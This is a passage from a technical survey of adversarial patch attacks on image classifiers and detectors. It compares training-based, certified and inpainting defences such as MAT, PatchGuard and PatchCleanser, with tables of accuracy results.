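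They trained small networks on equal numbers of clean and patched images, with 25 attack steps per patch. They then attacked each network from 33 random starts, with 100 or 1,000 steps each, and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs were:

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
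|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random pixels, random place | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial, fixed place | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial, random place | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial, shifted to raise the loss | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

A defence that assumes a fixed region can fail when the attacker uses a different one, as the third row shows. On traffic signs, the network trained with patches in one place kept 97.0% accuracy when the attacker used that place, but only 6.1% when the patch could move.

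In Rao and colleagues' experiments, patch training caused almost no loss of clean accuracy, unlike ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that patched images are so far from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, rectangle training lowered clean accuracy on the full set of traffic signs, though not on stop signs.

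The robust accuracies depend heavily on how thoroughly the attack searches. The best CIFAR-10 network in the table kept 75.6% accuracy against an attack with 50 steps from each of three starts, about 21 points more than against the full attack. An even longer search than the full attack might lower the accuracy further.

Shifting the patch may not be the best use of computation either. When each method was limited to 50 runs of the network per training patch, placing the patch at random and taking 50 steps on its pixels gave 64.3% on CIFAR-10 under the full attack, higher than any figure in the table. Trying all four shifts left only 10 steps for the pixels and gave 43.5%. On traffic signs, the best method under this limit tried one random shift per step and reached 89.6%.

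Rao and colleagues also tested universal patches on CIFAR-10, for one target class. The patches reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 25.2%, but the network trained with shifted patches kept 90.9%, almost its clean accuracy.

### Training against universal patches

A defender who expects only universal patches could train against exactly that threat. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, write the objective as

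$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,l}\big[L(\theta;\,A(p,x,l),\,y)\big]$$

where A pastes patch p into image x at a random place l. The maximum is now outside the average, so finding the worst patch takes a search over the whole dataset, and every update of θ makes the answer out of date.

Earlier methods took shortcuts. Universal adversarial training keeps one patch and improves it by a single gradient step each time the network changes. Shared adversarial training looks for a patch that works on the current batch of images. Meta adversarial training (MAT), the method that Metzen and colleagues propose, stores 1,000 patches, which start as pieces of training images. Each has its own target label and step size, which keeps the patches from all exploiting the same weakness. For each training image, MAT does the following:

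1. Draw five stored patches with random places and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Improve it with five gradient steps towards its target label.
3. Train the network on the patched image, with the correct label.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

For example, if a stored pixel is 0.40 and the five steps raise it to 0.60, its new stored value is 0.45. The stored patches thus change along with the network, and a few steps are enough to make a strong attack. The computation is similar to that of ordinary adversarial training.

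The researchers tested the methods on Tiny ImageNet, whose images measure 64 by 64 pixels, with patches of 24 by 24 pixels, about 14% of the area. They used four attacks, including one that starts from random pixels and one that starts from a piece of a photograph:

| Training | Clean | Random start | Photograph start | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
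| Adversarial | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Shared adversarial | 58% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| MAT | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

The accuracy of universal adversarial training falls from 41% to 9% when the attack starts from a photograph, because the model learned to resist the kind of patch that its own training search produced. If MAT's stored patches start as random pixels, it has a weaker form of the same problem, and its worst-case accuracy is 23% instead of 53%. The 53% is only an upper bound, because a fifth attack might reduce accuracy further.

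MAT also made a traffic-light detector more robust to patches, which covered only 0.45% of each image. Mean average precision, which falls when the detector misses lights or reports lights that aren't there, was 0.41 on clean images for every method. Under attack it fell to 0.09 with ordinary training and 0.26 with universal adversarial training. With MAT it was 0.35 when the stored patches started as random pixels and 0.38 when they started as pieces of images. The network with universal adversarial training still found almost as many of the real lights under attack as on clean images, so most of its drop came from false lights on or near the patch.

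## Defences that certify or remove patches

Training against patches leaves the true robust accuracy unknown, because a longer search may find a better patch. But the small size of a patch makes certificates possible. A 32 by 32 patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph, so most narrow strips of the photograph contain none of the attacker's pixels, and a mask in the right place hides all of them. If a defence classifies many partial views of an image, some of its predictions are therefore unaffected by the patch. The certified defences differ mainly in how they use the predictions to recover the correct label.

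### Early defences and their failure

The first patch defences tried to find and suppress the patch. Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, smooths areas where pixel values change abruptly. Digital watermarking, by Hayes, computes a saliency map and removes the pixels that affect the label most. *Jujutsu* (2021) points out that natural features can also exceed these methods' thresholds, so the methods flag many harmless images.

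Smoothing and watermarking both look effective against an attacker who doesn't account for them. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, tested them on 800 traffic signs. Patches made with Brown and colleagues' method lowered a network's accuracy from 97.4% to 45.1%. Smoothing raised it to 83.6% and watermarking to 80.3%.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues easily broke both defences with stronger attacks in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), much as Athalye and colleagues had broken defences against changes to the whole image. Levine and Feizi report that the new attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of Naseer and colleagues' defence to 14% in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020).

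### A certificate from interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues also proposed the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it. Pixels under the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, and the others keep their exact values. Each layer turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs. If the correct label's score is higher than every other score throughout these ranges, no patch in that place can change the prediction.

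In an image with pixels (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), a patch over the first pixel can set x₁ to any value from 0 to 1. One ReLU unit receives x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and outputs between 0.4 and 1.4. Another receives x₁ + x₃ − 1 and outputs between 0 and 0.5. If the correct label's lead is twice the first output minus the second, it is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. Because this is positive, the prediction is certified for this patch position. The true minimum is 0.8. The bound is lower because it combines the first unit's lowest output, which needs x₁ = 0, with the second unit's highest, which needs x₁ = 1. These errors accumulate in a deep network, so it has to learn weights that keep the ranges narrow.

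Training therefore takes a great deal of computation, which limits the method to small networks and small images. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) report in *PatchCleanser* that a network trained this way has 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.8% certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10. They consider the method computationally infeasible on ImageNet. However, Chiang and colleagues found that the robustness carried over well to patches of other shapes.

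### Counting votes from narrow strips

Levine and Feizi show the network only a small part of the image at a time, which avoids the need for bounds on its internal values. In one version of derandomised smoothing, the network receives a vertical strip of the image, with the rest hidden, and votes for a label. This is repeated with the strip moved one pixel to the right each time, wrapping around at the edge, until it has started at every column. The defence then outputs the label with the most votes.

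A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 strips of width s. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the correct label to its closest rival, so the prediction is safe if

$$n_{\text{correct}}-n_{\text{rival}}\ >\ 2(m+s-1)$$

where n counts the votes on the clean image. For example, a 32-pixel-wide image has 32 strips, and a patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 strips of width 4. If "dog" has 24 votes and "cat" has 6, an attack can at most change the count to 16 against 14, and "dog" still wins. If the count starts at 22 against 8, the attack can change it to 14 against 16, so this image has no certificate.

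Randomised smoothing, which certifies images against small ℓ2 changes, estimates probabilities from random samples. This method has few enough strips to evaluate every one, so its certificate is certain. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 56.2% of images against a 5 by 5 patch, almost twice as many as interval bounds do. But a narrow strip often shows too little to identify an object. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is only 44.4%, and certified accuracy against a 2% patch is 14.0%.

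### Small receptive fields

PatchGuard (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) gets its partial views from inside a single network. Each feature in a convolutional network depends on one area of the image, its receptive field. In an ordinary network, the last features depend on most of the image, so a patch can alter all of them. If each feature depends on only a 17 by 17 pixel square, and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, a 224 by 224 image has 676 features, and a 32 by 32 patch can affect at most 36 of them.

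One corrupted feature could have a value large enough to dominate a sum over all the features, so PatchGuard leaves some out. For each label, it sets negative evidence to zero, removes the window of features with the most evidence, and adds up the rest. The window is large enough to contain every feature that one patch can affect.

Suppose each of eight features in a row gives the correct label 3 points and a wrong label 1 point, and a patch can affect two neighbouring features. The attacker can give the wrong label any number of points through those two features, but the method then removes a window with at least as many, so the wrong label keeps at most 6 points, the total from the six unaffected features. The attacker can also reduce the correct label's points under the patch to zero, which leaves 18, and the method removes at most 6 more. The correct label therefore wins by at least 12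 to 6.

PatchGuard needs only one pass through the network, which takes 44 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.7 seconds for derandomised smoothing. It certifies 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images is 54.6%, well below the 80–90% of leading undefended networks, because small squares of an image hold little information about large objects.

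### Detecting a patch with one mask

A mask large enough to hide a patch can leave most of the object visible. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) defend against a 5 by 5 patch on a 28 by 28 image of a digit. They slide a 7 by 7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time, which gives a 22 by 22 grid of predictions. If the patch is away from the image's edge, the square hides it completely at a 3 by 3 block of positions. They train the network on images partly covered by such squares, so it should get the predictions at those nine positions right.

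The defence looks for 3 by 3 blocks whose predictions all agree, and raises an alarm if two such blocks have different labels. As long as the block that hides the patch gives the correct label, any block that agrees on a wrong label triggers the alarm. If there is no such block, the defence returns the correct label. The full version averages the network's confidence over each block and ignores the lowest of the nine values, so that a single error doesn't disqualify the block.

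For a large share of their test images, McCoyd and colleagues prove that no patch of the assumed size can cause an error without triggering the defence's alarm. But an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over. Benign images with a cluster of wrong predictions also cause false alarms.

### Recovering the label with two masks

PatchCleanser adds a second round of masks to find the correct label without raising an alarm. Its masks form a grid, spaced so that any patch of the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one. With the default of 36 masks, a 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image needs masks of 64 by 64 pixels, at most 33 pixels apart. The method then works as follows:

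1. Apply each mask separately and record the predicted labels. If they all agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep it in place and add every mask in the grid as a second mask.
3. If all the predictions with two masks agree with the prediction from the first mask, return that label.
4. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

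Suppose a patch makes a network label a photograph of a banana "toaster". Under most single masks, the patch stays visible and the network still predicts "toaster", but one mask hides the patch and the network predicts "banana". It still predicts "banana" when any second mask is added to that one, so the method returns "banana". If a different first mask leaves the patch visible and the network predicts "shoe", one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the prediction to "banana". The method rejects "shoe" because of this disagreement.

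An image is certified if the network labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The proof relies on the fact that a mask that hides the patch removes everything the attacker changed, so the masked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. At least one first-round prediction is therefore correct, and the predictions can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong label can't pass the second round either, because some second mask hides the patch and gives the correct label. If the most common label in the first round is wrong, the prediction under the mask that hides the patch differs from it. Adding any second mask to that one still gives the correct label, so the method returns it before reaching the last step.

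With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs and 36 single masks, which makes 666 different cases to check. The guarantee holds for any pixel values in the patch and for an attacker who knows the whole defence.

The proof holds for any network architecture, so PatchCleanser can use the most accurate network available. With a vision transformer, its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network, and it certifies 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

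Certified accuracy still depends on how well the network classifies masked images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Gains of over 50 points are too large to be chance, even though the tests used 2,000 images and each network was trained only once.

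### Vision transformers

Vision transformers also improved derandomised smoothing. A transformer divides an image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and can skip those that are completely hidden. If only a strip 16 pixels wide is visible, the transformer has to process at most 28 of the 196 squares in a 224 by 224 image.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists results for three such defences on ImageNet against a 32 by 32 patch. The smoothed vision transformer of Salman and colleagues certifies 38.3% of images, ViP 41.4% and VOT 41.2%, compared with 14.0% for derandomised smoothing with its original network. The three still have clean accuracies of only 69–71%, about ten points below those of the masking methods.

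### The best certified results

The table compares the methods, mostly on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Times in milliseconds are for classifying one image, as measured by Xiang and colleagues. Times in seconds are for certifying one image, calculated from the hours that Zhou and colleagues report for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, partly on different hardware. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser.

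| Defence | Data and patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 47.8% | 30.8% | Very expensive training |
| Derandomised smoothing | ImageNet, 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard | ImageNet, 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| VOT | ImageNet, 2% | 71.4% | 41.2% | 3.0 s to certify |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | ImageNet, 2% | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
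| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | ImageNet, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet, 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
| MSGreedyCutout | ImageNet, 2% | 82.4% | 64.9% | – |
| MRCert (2026) | ImageNet, 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | 2.4 s to certify |
| CertMask (2025), claimed | ImageNet, 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | About 1,200 masks |
| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training (2026) | Traffic signs, 2.4% | – | 60.0% | 666 passes to certify |

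The highest figure is doubtful. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks that hides every possible patch k times, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

Their proofs show that the masks cover every patch, but not that this rule returns the correct label. Suppose that the network outputs "banana" under the six masks that hide the patch, and that the attacker designs the patch so that the network also outputs "banana" under one other mask and "toaster" under all the rest. "Banana" now appears seven times, so the rule returns "toaster". Such a patch might not exist for a particular network, but a certificate would have to rule it out.

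The single round doesn't clearly take less computation either. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 1,176 masks for this patch size, while PatchCleanser needs only 36 when its first-round predictions all agree, as they usually do on clean images.

Without CertMask, the highest ImageNet figure is 64.9%, for MSGreedyCutout, a transformer-based defence that Lyu and colleagues include in their comparison.

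### Images that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean test image whose correct label is known. In use, a system receives unlabelled images, some of which may already contain a patch. It could check whether the image gets the same label under every pair of masks as it does unmasked. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean image passes this check, no successfully attacked version of it can pass, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label.

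MRCert uses a different test for attacked images. It looks for a first mask that gives the image a predicted label that stays the same when any three further masks are added. If it finds one, and the image has at most one patch, that label is guaranteed to match the one MRCert would return for the clean version, so it is correct whenever the clean prediction is. The extra masks make this test much harder to pass. Against a 2% patch, MRCert certifies 39.5% of clean ImageNet images, but only 15.6% are certain to keep a certificate after any patch attack.

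Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image area. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the successfully attacked ImageNet images, while PatchCURE did so for none of them.

### Painting over the patch

Other defences locate the patch and fill in the area it covers, which is called inpainting. They offer no certificate, but they give the classifier a complete image instead of one with a blank square. In Chen and Wei's version, one part of a neural network detects the patch's edges and another detects the unusually large feature values that patches tend to cause. A third part fills in the region, guided by the mean and spread of the surrounding features. The network is trained to make the repaired image resemble the original in both its pixels and the features that a separate network computes from it.

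On traffic signs with patches covering 5% of the image, the method raised average accuracy across three networks and three attacks to 87.1%, compared with 64.5% for local gradient smoothing. But the attacks in this comparison targeted the classifier without the defence, the same kind of test that had made the early defences look strong. The researchers also found that the method was much less effective against patches with smoother edges than those in training, or with very different shapes.

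*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defences for object detectors against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. These attacks substantially bypassed most of the defences. Among defences that find or outline the patch, only PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, held up better than NutNet, another generative defence. The paper attributes this to the diffusion model's randomness, which makes the attack harder to train. Athalye and colleagues had overcome similar randomness by averaging gradients over many draws, so a more thorough attack might weaken DIFFender further.

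### Patch size, shape and number

Every certificate assumes a maximum patch size. If the patch is larger, PatchCleanser's masks may never hide it completely, and the proof fails. A defender can assume a larger patch, but certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64 by 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 one, which covers a quarter of the image.

Patches of other shapes need other masks, and a rectangle with 1% of the pixels can be nearly square or a thin strip across the whole image. Xiang and colleagues show that masks based on six rectangles can cover every such shape. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any 1% rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

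With two patches, the defence must try every pair of masks in each round, and a certificate requires the correct label under every combination of up to four masks. For 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations to check from 666 to 66,711. Certified accuracy on the same 500 images was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square.

Masking is harder to apply to object detectors than to classifiers. A classifier can often recognise a large object with part of it hidden, but a 64 by 64 mask can completely hide a distant traffic light. The detector then correctly reports nothing, so its outputs under different masks disagree even without an attack. A patch can also create false objects elsewhere in the image, as in Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light tests, so a full certificate would have to cover both false and real objects.

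Real patches can also break the assumption that nothing outside the region changes. A sticker that casts a shadow or reflects light onto the object alters pixels that the mask leaves visible.

### Patch certificates and Wasserstein certificates

PatchCleanser and WRM start from different limits on the attacker, and their certificates also guarantee different things:

| | WRM | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
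| Limit on the attacker | Average transport cost across the data | One region of limited size in each image |
| Condition on the network | Smooth loss and a high enough penalty γ | Correct label under every pair of masks |
| What the certificate bounds | Average loss | Errors on each certified image |
| Small change to every pixel | Covered within the budget | Not covered |
| Extreme change to a small region | Covered only within the budget | Covered up to the assumed size |

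A 32 by 32 colour patch can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 55, far more than the radii that randomised smoothing certifies on ImageNet. PatchCleanser's proof does not depend on this distance because its masks remove the changed pixels. But the proof no longer applies if every colour value in the image changes by 4/255, an ℓ2 distance of about 6, because every mask then leaves some altered pixels visible.

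The patch certificate also bounds errors directly, without converting from loss. If the test images were not used to build the defence, Hoeffding's inequality extends the 62.1% result on 50,000 ImageNet images to new photographs from the same source, lowering it by about 0.7 points at 99% confidence.

This kind of certificate can also cover a dataset-wide budget that limits the share of images the attacker may patch. PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certifies 62.1%, so patches can cause new errors on at most 21.8% of images. An attacker who may patch 30% of images can therefore lower accuracy by at most 21.8 points.
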